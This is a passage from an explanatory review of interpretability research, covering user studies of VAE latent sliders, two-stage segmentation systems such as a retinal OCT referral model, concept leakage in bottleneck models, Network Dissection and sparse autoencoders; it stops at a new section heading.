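Suppose each of two sliders had moved a heart in a straight line along a different diagonal. To move the heart ten pixels to the right, a person would use the first slider to move it five pixels right and five down, then the second to move it five pixels right and five up. After the first step the heart would be on the wrong row, so someone adjusting one slider at a time might undo a correct move.

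Little in a VAE discourages this arrangement, because the encoder's noise favours diagonal directions about as much as horizontal and vertical ones. The two sliders still separated position from shape and rotation, an improvement over the auto-encoder, but they did not match the directions a person would choose.

The Sinelines VAE was easier to work with. Another student quickly found one slider for slope and one for vertical position, though the parameters of the wave were still mixed. Both VAEs had a DCI score of 0.40, but online participants gave them different difficulty ratings. They rated the dSprites VAE at 6.2, close to the dSprites auto-encoder, and the Sinelines VAE at 4.1, almost the same as the true factors. Ross and colleagues suggest that the dSprites VAE's confusing position sliders may explain the difference. If so, some mixtures of properties may be much harder for people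 to use than others, and readers can't always tell from a single score which properties a model mixes.

### Guessing a value from static pictures

For comparison, the researchers ran a second task with the kind of pictures that papers usually print. Participants saw one image and had to say whether its value in a given latent dimension was low, medium or high. One version showed latent traversals for that dimension, in five rows of seven images. The other showed groups of eight example images for low, medium and high values. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

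The second task did not separate good models from bad ones. With grouped examples from dSprites, participants were right 61% of the time for the auto-encoder, 76% for the VAE and 75% for the true factors. On Sinelines, they were right most often for the auto-encoder, at 81%, compared with 67% for the VAE and 65% for the true factors. No difference in the task met the strict significance threshold. When asked whether the dimension made sense, participants gave all three models nearly the same rating, between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5 with grouped examples.

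The think-aloud sessions suggest several reasons:

- **People matched pictures without forming an idea of the dimension.** One participant began by working out what the dimension meant, then found that this was irrelevant to the answer.
- **Some auto-encoder questions were too easy.** The high and low examples from the Sinelines auto-encoder varied so little that participants could recognise the right group at a glance.
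- **Some questions about true factors were nearly impossible.** A rotation close to zero and one close to a full turn are at opposite ends of the scale but look the same. Likewise, a change in a wave's frequency is invisible if its amplitude is close to zero.

The layout of the images also affected how well participants answered. They did poorly on traversals of horizontal position, where the shape moves in the same direction as the row of images, but answered almost perfectly when the shape moved vertically.

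These results are another reason to be cautious about latent traversals. A person looking at a fixed set of pictures can feel as confident about an entangled dimension as about a true factor, and the difference may appear only when they have to use the dimension together with the others. People didn't have to name dimensions in this task, so the results don't show that traversals are useless for naming them.

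### Understanding or blind search

Participants can solve the matching task without understanding the sliders, by moving each one until the percentage stops rising and then going on to the next. Several of the students did this with the auto-encoder. One pointed out that it took less mental effort than trying to understand the model, and that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

Ross and colleagues considered whether everyone might have searched blindly and just happened to succeed more often with the models that the team expected to be interpretable. They argued that a blind search should be easier with a model that can produce fewer kinds of image, and a model with a high reconstruction error can probably produce fewer. On MNIST, the error was 15.5 for the auto-encoder, 20.8 for the labelled model and 25.4 for the β-TCVAE. The labelled model therefore had more possibilities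 to search than the β-TCVAE, but people did better with it. On Sinelines, the true-factor model could produce every curve exactly, and it had the highest completion rate.

People's performance improved most consistently from the early questions to the late ones with the true-factor and labelled models, as it would if they were learning what the controls did. With the auto-encoder, it sometimes got worse.

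The reply does not fully settle the matter, because the difficulty of a blind search depends on more than the number of possible images. If each slider changes a separate property, adjusting the sliders one at a time may work in a single pass, whereas a mixed code would need many rounds. Disentangled models could therefore be easier to use even for someone who didn't understand what the sliders do. Testing every model with a program that adjusts one slider at a time would show how much of the difference between models comes from this effect.

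On dSprites, at least, the agreement percentage alone is a poor guide. The disagreement is the total difference between the pixels of the two images, divided by their total brightness. If the two shapes don't overlap, the agreement is 0% no matter how far apart they are, so the percentage doesn't show which way to move the shape. A person who can see the target and knows which slider moves the shape sideways has a clear advantage.

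### What the matching test leaves uncertain

The agreement score also affects who counts as successful. If a white 10 × 10 pixel square on dSprites is one pixel to the right of its target, 20 of the two squares' combined 200 pixels differ, so the agreement is 90% and the attempt just passes. If the square is two pixels off, the agreement is 80% and the attempt fails.

The MNIST task measures similarity by intersection over union, which gives thin lines low scores when they are slightly out of place. If a vertical stroke three pixels wide is one pixel too far to the side, it shares two columns with the target stroke, and the two strokes together cover four. The score is therefore 50%, below the 75% target. Eight of the ten students said the percentage didn't match their own sense of similarity, and some were frustrated when the images looked alike but the score stayed low. Some attempts may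 therefore have been recorded as failures only because of how similarity was measured.

The MNIST results exclude participants who solved none of the seven questions, because some had given up and others hadn't noticed that they could use the buttons. The team kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional labelled model but only 42% for the ten-dimensional auto-encoder. Counting the excluded participants as having solved nothing would lower the completion rate from 0.71 to about 0.62 for the labelled model and from 0.35 to about 0.15 for the auto-encoder. This would widen the gap between the models, so the exclusions probably made the auto-encoder look better than it was.

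The images were also very simple, and none of the models had more than ten continuous dimensions. The researchers expect dozens or hundreds of sliders to overwhelm people unless they can group or label them, or only a few matter at a time. Stable Diffusion's VAE outputs 16,384 numbers for an image, which is far above that range.

### Faces with up to ten sliders

Few later studies test how people use generative latent dimensions, at least in the machine-learning literature, though medical journals may contain others. The closest, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), uses a GAN instead of a VAE. In it, 138 people tried to match photographic faces generated by StyleGAN2, using between one and ten sliders.

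The sliders controlled the principal components of the network's internal codes, ordered by how much they varied. Each participant completed 14 tasks with no time limit, seven with plain sliders and seven with "filmstrip" sliders that showed five preview images along their length. Dang and colleagues left out the percentage shown in the earlier study because some of that study's participants had relied on it and ignored what the sliders did.

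Their statistical model estimated that each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. The final match was also less accurate with more sliders. When participants rated how interpretable the individual sliders were, each additional slider multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.66, so going from one slider to five would reduce those odds to about a fifth of their original value. The researchers recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

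A filmstrip is a latent traversal that starts from the current image and changes whenever the person moves another slider, which avoids the problem of a traversal made from a different starting image. Filmstrips helped people choose which slider to move next. With plain sliders, participants often moved away from the target at first to find out what each slider did, and this pattern disappeared with filmstrips. But filmstrips did not significantly improve accuracy or completion time. Some people found them distracting, and of the 78 who suggested improvements, 35% asked for labels.

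The study compared ways of presenting one model, so it can't show whether a more disentangled model of faces would be easier to use. It does show that extra dimensions make a model of photographs substantially harder to use when the dimensions have no names. This effect was hard to detect on MNIST.

### When experts and other raters take part

Experts sometimes evaluate VAEs without evaluating the latent dimensions. Three expert readers rated image quality for *MedVAE* (2025), a family of auto-encoders that compress medical images. Such ratings can show whether compression preserves the details a doctor needs, but not whether a doctor could understand any of the latent dimensions.

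Researchers who examine the dimensions often judge them by eye. *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs* (2023) describes finding the latent dimension that most influences a classifier's diagnosis, traversing it and looking for changes typical of the disease. The evaluation left out X-rays with more than one condition, which are harder to interpret. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025), the researchers traversed every dimension of all their VAEs and displayed some of the more meaningful results. Neither procedure tests whether someone who had not built the model would reach the same conclusion.

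*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a larger study of a simpler judgement, suggests that this can't be taken for granted. In the study, 432 people sorted 1,059 dimensions from vision models according to whether they represented meaning, visual appearance, both or neither. The researchers measured how consistent the majority label was between two halves of the raters, where 1 is perfect consistency. The median was 0.77 for "neither", 0.49 for visual dimensions, 0.43 for dimensions of meaning and 0.35 for those that combined the two. When people disagreed about a combined dimension, they chose "meaning" and "visual" about equally often. These models do not generate images, so raters could not test a label by moving a slider. Still, they had trouble agreeing on just four broad categories, and naming a dimension is more open-ended.

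### Automatic substitutes for human judgement

User studies are slow, so researchers have looked for quantities a program can compute instead. Some ask another model to write the description. *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (2024) describes a system that makes a traversal and asks GPT-4-vision, a model that accepts images and text, to explain it. The system collects several answers and uses an uncertainty measure to choose one or report that there is no clear explanation.

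*LatentExplainer* (2024) applies a similar approach to VAEs and diffusion models. Three annotators, all students with at least an undergraduate degree, looked at the same fixed set of images and wrote down the pattern they saw, or "No clear explanation". The evaluation then used automatic measures of text similarity to compare the wording of the model's explanations with theirs. In the earlier slider study, people who saw similar pictures were no more confident about true factors than about an auto-encoder's dimensions, so a high similarity score may not mean that people can use the dimensions.

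Other substitutes test for a relation between a dimension and a recorded attribute. *Attri-VAE* (2022) reports an "interpretability score" close to 1.0 for most shape and clinical attributes of medical images, compared with an average of 0.11 for a β-VAE. But Attri-VAE's training forces chosen dimensions to rise with chosen attributes, so the score mainly confirms that the training worked. It measures how well dimensions correspond to attributes, without requiring anyone to interpret the dimensions.

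**Perceptual distance.** Zhu, Xu and Tao, in *Where and What?*, start from the idea that an interpretable dimension should produce a simple change. Their score, traversal perceptual length, requires neither labels nor participants:

1. A program traverses one latent dimension in small steps from −4 to 4.
2. It measures the difference between each pair of neighbouring images, using the features of a network trained to recognise objects.
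3. It adds up these differences, averages the total over many starting images, and repeats the process for every active dimension.

A low total perceptual length counts as a sign of disentanglement. In one model of rendered rooms, one dimension controlled the colour of the wall and another controlled the colour of the floor. The researchers rotated these two dimensions to produce mixtures, which were still statistically independent. The perceptual length was lowest when each dimension again controlled one colour, so it could detect mixing that a test of independence would miss.

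They then measured perceptual length on 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Its rank correlation with DCI was 0.44 over all the models, and 0.72 over those with more than four active dimensions. Without this filter, a model that leaves out some of the factors can get a better score, because unused dimensions add nothing to the total. They also trained 30 of their own models and kept the ten with the best perceptual length. These averaged 84.2% on Kim and Mnih's test, compared with 83.5% for ten models chosen without using perceptual length.

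Both the correlation and the practical test compare perceptual length with scores based on known factors, and neither involved people. The network features used to compute perceptual length also don't fully match human perception. On photographs of faces, a dimension that controlled colour saturation received a very low value, although a person would easily recognise the change. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater sensitivity to changes in image content.

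**Predicting which dimension changed.** *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a method that imitates a person learning what a dimension does from a few examples. A program generates 10,000 pairs of images, each pair differing in one latent dimension, and subtracts one image from the other. A network learns from a small share of these differences to predict which dimension changed, and its accuracy on the rest is the score. For dSprites, the network learns from only 100 pairs.

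Dimensions that are easy to tell apart can still be hard to use. If one slider moves a shape along a rising diagonal and another along a falling one, the difference images are as distinctive as those for horizontal and vertical movement, so a network could score just as well on them. But with a similar pair of sliders, the student in the dSprites pilot experiment ended up trying things at random.

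## The segmentation map as a representation that people can read

After training a VAE, people have to work out what its latent dimensions mean, and they often fail. A segmentation map doesn't need this step because people choose its classes before training. Retraining the network may shift a region's boundaries but doesn't change what its label means.

In a two-stage system, a segmentation network turns an image into a map of named regions, and a second network makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, from the map alone. The second network therefore can't use anything in the image that the map leaves out.

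### Retinal scans in two stages

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues built such a system for patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London (*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, 2018). It takes in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to image the retina in three dimensions. Its main output is one of four referral decisions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. Urgent cases are those where new blood vessels are growing from the layer beneath the retina.

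The first stage is a three-dimensional U-Net that assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to one of 15 classes. Twelve are regions of the eye, both healthy and diseased, such as the retina, fluid within it and fluid beneath it. The other three are faults in the scan, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists outlined these classes in 877 scans, but in only about three of each scan's 128 slices, which took about as much work as outlining 21 complete scans.

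The second stage was trained on 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients. The segmentation network produced the segmentation maps for these scans, so people only had to supply the diagnosis and the correct referral, which they determined by searching clinical notes and reviewing the scans.

The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients, using records from after the first visit to establish the correct referral. The system was wrong for 5.5% of these patients, but it never assigned an urgent patient to observation only. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's error rate, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them performed about as well as the system.

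For comparison, the team trained a network of nearly the same design as the second stage to predict the referral directly from the raw scan. Its error rate was also 5.5%. Using the readable map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, which suggests that the 15 classes contain most of the information needed for these four decisions.

### Several maps for one scan

Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to specialists. The eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of cases with all the available information. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five segmentation networks, each with different starting weights and a different order of training images. The five maps tend to agree where the tissue is clear and differ where it is ambiguous. A clinician can view the maps one after another to see which regions are in doubt, which a single confidence score would not show.

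Five classification networks then process each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results, so the referral depends on all five maps. The classification networks receive a coarser version of each map, with 43 slices instead of 128, so a clinician may see details that did not affect the decision.

### Changing the scanner

The strongest evidence for the two-stage design comes from a second type of scanner, from a different company. Its images have higher contrast, and the original segmentation network labelled some of the sharper structures as extra layers of retina. The referral was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients.

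Ophthalmologists then outlined 527 slices from 152 scans made on the new machine. The team added a few layers specific to each machine to the segmentation networks, retrained them on scans from both machines, and left the classification networks unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients out of 116. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. Five retina specialists, who also had photographs and notes, each made between two and four errors on the same patients.

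The classification networks could be reused because "fluid beneath the retina" means the same thing on both machines. If a VAE had supplied the intermediate representation, retraining it on the new images could have reordered or mixed its dimensions, and the second stage would have needed retraining too. However, De Fauw and colleagues compared the two-stage system with the direct network only on the first scanner, so the direct network might also have adapted to the second with a modest number of new examples.

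Later retinal research has also combined segmentation with classification. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* compares classifiers that work on OCT images with and without prior automated segmentation. Saeidian, Riazi-Esfahani and colleagues (2025), in *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images*, describe a two-step system that outlines the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina and classifies diabetic retinopathy, for which changes in that zone are an important sign. They present it as a feasibility study at one hospital in Tehran. De Fauw and colleagues suggested a randomised controlled trial as the next step for their own system.

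### Street scenes in terms of parts and materials

A named layer can also go inside an existing network. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, call the result a semantic bottleneck network. They started with PSPNet, a network that segments street photographs into 19 classes such as road, person and car, and changed it as follows:

1. They chose an intermediate layer and trained simple linear classifiers to convert its activations into scores for 70 concepts at each position. The concepts were 59 parts, such as a car's headlight or a person's torso, and 11 materials, such as brick and skin. A separate dataset provided labelled examples.
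2. They inserted these classifiers into the network, so that the later layers received only the 70 scores.
3. They retrained the later layers and left everything before them fixed.

The concepts include a car's door but not the car itself. A layer that identified whole cars would only have moved the segmentation earlier in the network.

The accuracy cost depended on where the team inserted the layer. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the 19 classes.

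| Position of the named layer | Values replaced by 70 scores | Average IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No named layer | – | 76.2 |
| Block 1 | 128 | 74.4 |
| Block 2 | 256 | 74.7 |
| Block 3 | 512 | 73.1 |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 |
| After the pyramid module, which pools context from wide areas | 4,096 | 72.8 |
| Second-to-last layer | 512 | 65.1 |

PSPNet scored 78.5% before the experiment, but further training without a named layer lowered this to 76.2%, which is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the drop from adding a named layer ranges from nothing to 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy also falls when there are fewer concepts. With the layer after the pyramid module, the average IoU was 76.4% with 377 concepts, 65.1% with 36 and 26.0% with six.

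The named scores can help a person diagnose errors. In one group of errors, the network labelled construction beacons as people with over 90% confidence. The score for skin was more than four standard deviations above its average there, probably because of the beacons' colour, and the score for feet was also high. In another case, the network labelled a person in a doorway as part of the building. The scores for leg, torso and foot were all low, so the information had been lost before it reached the named layer. The network failed differently on a person standing between cars. The scores for parts of a person were clearly raised, but those for parts of a car were higher still.

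### Whether the map explains the decision

A readable map limits what a decision can depend on, but it doesn't show how the second network weighs the regions. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos (2020) criticizes semantic bottleneck networks for this, whose later layers are highly non-linear and hard to study. A single linear layer would be easier to read, since each concept would have one fixed weight, but a concept's effect could not depend on which others were present. Marcos proposes a compromise in which the decision depends on a few small groups of concepts.

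De Fauw and colleagues' system predicts two minor diagnoses, drusen (small deposits beneath the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a film on the retina's surface), using a simple rule based on the volume of the matching class in the map. A person can follow that rule completely. The referral, however, comes from deep networks that process about 4.5 million voxels per map, and the study did not test whether clinicians could predict the referral from the maps.

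To test whether their named scores had the expected effect, Losch and colleagues set all positive scores for building-related concepts to zero and segmented the images again. With the named layer at block 4, the IoU for buildings fell from 91.4% to zero, while the IoU for cars barely changed. Removing bicycle-related concepts also worsened the segmentation of motorbikes, which is reasonable because both have wheels and handlebars. With the named layer after the pyramid module, however, buildings still had an IoU of 25.5%, so the network must have used other scores to detect them. Some of these, such as the score for brick, may have been legitimate evidence.

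Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the concepts' names. The team replaced the relevant concepts with randomly chosen ones unrelated to streets. Small sets of these did worse, but with 86 or more the difference in pixel accuracy was negligible. (Pixel accuracy gives little weight to small or rare objects, so the IoU might have shown a larger gap.) A score for an irrelevant concept is still a weighted sum of the original activations, and 86 such sums can preserve much of the information about a street, which the later layers can use regardless of what the scores are called.

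### A difference between 0.70 and 0.72

Leakage is information that passes through a labelled representation without being expressed by its labels. Suppose a segmentation network outputs a probability of fluid, p, for each voxel, and a second network uses these probabilities to decide whether a patient needs urgent referral. If p is 0.70 for a voxel in one scan and 0.72 in another, a person sees fluid in both, probably in the same colour. But the second network can compute 1,000 × (p − 0.71), which is −10 for the first scan and +10 for the second, and treat the two cases as opposites.

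If developers train both networks together on the final decision, the first network can learn to give fluid a score of 0.70 in urgent cases and 0.72 in the rest. This barely affects the accuracy of the fluid label, but it lets the second network base its decisions on something other than fluid. Such leakage can also happen when developers train the networks separately, as with Losch and colleagues' irrelevant concepts, because graded scores may contain information that the training did not target.

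Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. As *Concept Bottleneck Models* explains, these first predict a set of concepts chosen by people, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then use the predicted concepts to make the decision. They usually have one value per concept for the whole image, so experiments on them don't directly measure leakage in segmentation maps. A segmentation map has a value for every class at every voxel, so it can carry far more hidden information.

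### Experiments on leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of concept models that looked almost equally accurate, then replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true values. If a model's decisions depend only on the concepts, correcting the concepts should not make the decisions worse. The last column of the table shows how far accuracy fell below that of a decision network trained on the true concepts. The concept weight is how much predicting the concepts correctly counted during training, relative to getting the final decision right.

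| Dataset | Form of concept values | Concept weight | Concept accuracy | Decision accuracy | Accuracy lost after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities | 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Artificial table | Unbounded scores | 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Unbounded scores | 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Unbounded scores | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
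| 3DShapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3DShapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The last model predicted every concept correctly, yet replacing its probabilities with the true zeros and ones lowered its task accuracy by 67 percentage points. Its decisions depended on exact values that a person would have rounded to zero or one. The researchers chose these pairs to show that accurate concept predictions can hide leakage, so the table doesn't show how common such severe cases are.

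Interventions also have limits as a test. Parisini and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy reveals leakage, but good performance after an intervention doesn't rule it out. They therefore propose measuring the hidden information directly. If *c* is the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the predicted value and *y* the correct decision, the leakage for that concept is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

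where I is mutual information and H is entropy.

For example, suppose half of all scans show fluid, half need urgent referral, and the two are unrelated. For scans with fluid, a model's output for the fluid concept is 0.70 if the scan is urgent and 0.72 if it isn't. For scans without fluid, the outputs are 0.20 and 0.22. Every prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. The true presence of fluid provides none of the one bit of information needed to determine urgency, but the predicted value provides all of it, so the leakage score is 1, the maximum. Across eight datasets, this score, averaged over all concepts, had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost after intervention.

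*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another test, which begins with the concepts least correlated with the decision. One simple classifier predicts the decision from the true values of these concepts, and another uses their predicted values. If the predicted values predict the decision better, they contain information about it that the true values do not.

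A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the score for four types of concept model, each trained once. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector and so has more room for extra information. The lowest score was 0.002, for a model whose concepts leaked nothing into the decision because it decides from the image and doesn't use them.

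### Hard labels and their price

The most direct remedy is to round each value before the second network receives it. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.70 and 0.72 both become 1, and the difference disappears. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that used these hard labels and learned concepts and decisions separately. Likewise, in De Fauw and colleagues' system, the segmentation networks never train on the referral, and the classification networks receive one definite class per voxel.

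Hard labels are less effective at preventing hidden signals in a segmentation map than in a short list of concepts. A segmentation network trained on the final decision could encode a signal by moving the edge of a region by one voxel. Training it separately removes the incentive to do this, but the classification networks in the retinal system learned from automatically drawn maps and could have picked up systematic quirks in them. If the segmentation network tended to draw ragged edges around fluid in one disease, the classification networks could use the raggedness while a clinician saw only fluid.

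Giving more weight to the concepts during training also reduced leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, but the leakage levelled off above zero. At weights above about 10, the models started to learn the decision poorly or leak more.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) relates the problem to two properties of a representation. A representation is sufficient if it retains all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. Training for concept accuracy encourages sufficiency but does not require minimality. The paper describes hard labels as an ad hoc way to limit this other information.

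Removing leakage can make a model less accurate, especially when the chosen concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. A model trained for accuracy may encode clues about the spread in the value for aggressiveness, and a doctor who corrects that value then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) is more favourable to leakage, noting that a decision network restricted to the concepts can perform substantially worse. For people who rely on the labels, though, adding a concept for the cancer's spread is a better solution in the biopsy example, because a doctor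 can see and correct it.

### What the labels leave out

A segmentation map records where each class is and how much of it there is, but not how the tissue looks inside a region. Two patches of retina with the same outline but different textures are therefore identical in the map. The map can show severity if a disease worsens by spreading, because the region grows, but not if the disease only makes the same tissue brighter or more inflamed.

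Classes can also be too broad. The retinal system has one label for bright material beneath the retina, which can be scar tissue or blood. In one difficult case, the map for an 84-year-old man with advanced loss of retinal tissue showed this material, which De Fauw and colleagues interpret as a sign of earlier vessel growth. The map had no separate labels for old and active growth. The system suggested urgent referral because new vessels might be growing, but the correct referral was routine.

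Something that belongs to no class still receives a label. Losch and colleagues' 70 concepts, for example, included nothing like the construction beacons, so the network gave the beacons high scores for skin and feet. Networks that segment from a free-text phrase make it easier to add a class, but someone still has to know which class is missing.

De Fauw and colleagues suggest that future maps could give each voxel several labels or add continuous channels for properties such as inflammation. Learned shape factors could describe a region's outline in more detail. Continuous channels would let the map show severity, but they would bring back the graded values that make leakage easy. They would therefore need the same tests as the concept models.

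### When the segmentation is wrong

The second network can't use the image to correct a mistaken map. In one retinal scan, a weak signal in part of the image led some segmentation networks to mark a hole in the retina that was not there. The system was then uncertain whether the eye was normal or needed a routine referral. A clinician who compared the map with the scan could find the cause and discard the suggestion, which would be harder with a network that gave only a referral.

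Disagreement between the five maps can be a sign of such errors. Before retraining, the maps differed strongly on scans from the second scanner. But the five networks learned from the same annotated scans, so they may all make the same mistake and agree on a wrong map. The 5.5% error rate applies only to scans of usable quality, because the test results exclude scans with severe faults on the assumption that a clinic would normally repeat them.

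## The hidden features of segmentation networks

A segmentation map has named classes, but the layers that produce it compute many unnamed values, some of which carry information that the map leaves out. Chatterjee and Poullis (2019), in *Semantic Segmentation from Remote Sensor Data and the Exploitation of Latent Learning*, trained a network on aerial photographs whose labels distinguished only buildings from everything else. Without training it further, they used its last few layers to sort the remaining pixels into roads, cars, trees, low vegetation and clutter.

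They report the F1 score, which for masks is the same as the Dice score. It is twice the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. The earlier pair of 10 × 10 squares, offset by two pixels, has a Dice score of 2 × 80/200 = 0.80 and an IoU of 0.67. The hidden values gave F1 scores of 54% for roads, 43% for low vegetation, 24% for trees, 18% for clutter and 10% for cars.

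How good these scores are depends on how common each class is. Marking every pixel as road would score 46% if roads covered 30% of the image, while marking every pixel as car would score only 2% if cars covered 1%. The low score for cars may therefore be better evidence of hidden information than the high score for roads.

### Naming a unit from its overlap with masks

One way to name a hidden unit is to compare where it is active with hand-drawn masks. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional layer. It applies the same computation at every position, so its output for an image is a coarse grid of values called an activation map. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

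1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and keep the pixels at or above the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, compute one IoU between the unit's masks and the concept's masks, pooling the pixels of the whole dataset.
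5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

In effect, the procedure tests each unit as a small segmentation network for 1,197 concepts. The number of different concepts among the names given to a layer's units then measures how interpretable the layer is.

An IoU of 0.04 is a weak match, since two masks of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. But a much higher threshold would exclude good detectors of large things. If sky covers 10% of the pixels, a unit whose mask covers 0.5%, all of it sky, would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks.

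They checked the names on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained to recognise kinds of place. For each unit, online raters looked at 15 images with the patches that most activated it highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The check covered only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person, which included 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Raters accepted the automatic name for 71% of these units, and a second group of raters accepted the human description for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic names did worse there partly because Broden has few concepts for simple visual patterns.

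In the last layer, raters confirmed an automatic name for about 138 units, or 54%. Even a confirmed name may not be the right one. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both names can fit the same highlighted patches, but only "horizontal lines" suggests that the unit would also respond to a photograph of a window blind.

### What happens when the units are mixed

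Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer's activations would match some concept, which would mean that single units are not special. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them by multiplying the activations by a random rotation matrix Q, much as the sum and difference of two VAE dimensions form a rotated code. The later layers can undo the rotation by first multiplying by the transpose of Q, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same.

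The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more. Single units are therefore more likely than random mixtures of units to match a concept we can name, and two layers that support identical outputs can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. One likely reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately in each unit, which distinguishes single units from mixtures of them during training.

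The experiment doesn't rule out that some other, carefully chosen set of directions would be more readable than the units. It also doesn't show that a named unit has only one meaning, because the procedure keeps only each unit's best match.

Bau and colleagues tested 24 networks, but none was a segmentation network. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied a similar procedure to three networks that outline brain tumours. Some filters matched the whole tumour or the oedema (swelling) around it. Others seemed to mark white and grey matter, which the training data did not label. The researchers could compute an IoU only for the labelled tumour regions, so they identified the other concepts by eye.

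They also cleaned up each filter's mask by removing isolated pixels and keeping only the largest active region inside the brain. This makes the mask easier to read but would hide any second structure that the filter responded to.

### Why one unit can have several meanings

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts, like the filter for both heads and tails that Zhang and Zhu described. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires that changing the unit's activation affect the network's behaviour for both concepts.

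The usual explanation is superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction, meaning its own combination of unit activations. Suppose a layer has only two units but needs to represent oedema, a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) and the edge of the skull. It could use three directions 120° apart:

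- oedema: (1, 0)
- ventricle: (−0.5, 0.87)
- skull edge: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit changes with all three features, so it can't be named after just one. A later layer can still tell them apart by taking the dot product of the two activations with each feature's direction. If only oedema is present, this gives 1 for oedema and −0.5 for each of the others, and setting negative values to zero leaves only oedema. But if oedema and a ventricle are present together, each gives 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement therefore works best when the features rarely occur at the same place.

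No rotation of two axes can line up with three such directions. To give each feature its own number, the code needs more numbers than the layer has units.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides this longer code. Researchers train it on the activations of a network they have already trained, and leave that network unchanged. If x is the list of activations at one position, the SAE computes

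z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and σ sets most values to zero. Each number in z is a feature, and its column in W_dec is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction, x̂. In the example with two units, a successful SAE would rewrite the oedema activation (1, 0) as (1, 0, 0) and the ventricle activation (−0.5, 0.87) as (0, 1, 0).

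Unlike a VAE, an SAE usually has many more features than input dimensions, so it could just copy its input. To prevent this, training also has to keep most features inactive. Some SAEs do this by penalizing the total size of the feature values. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest values for each input and set the rest to zero.

A sparse code can still divide things differently from the way people do. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three common failures:

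- **Splitting** spreads one concept over several features.
- **Absorption** leaves gaps in a general feature, which more specialised features fill.
- **Composition** merges concepts that often occur together. If oedema nearly always surrounds a tumour's core, for instance, one feature for both makes the code sparser than two separate features would.

### Features of brain-tumour networks

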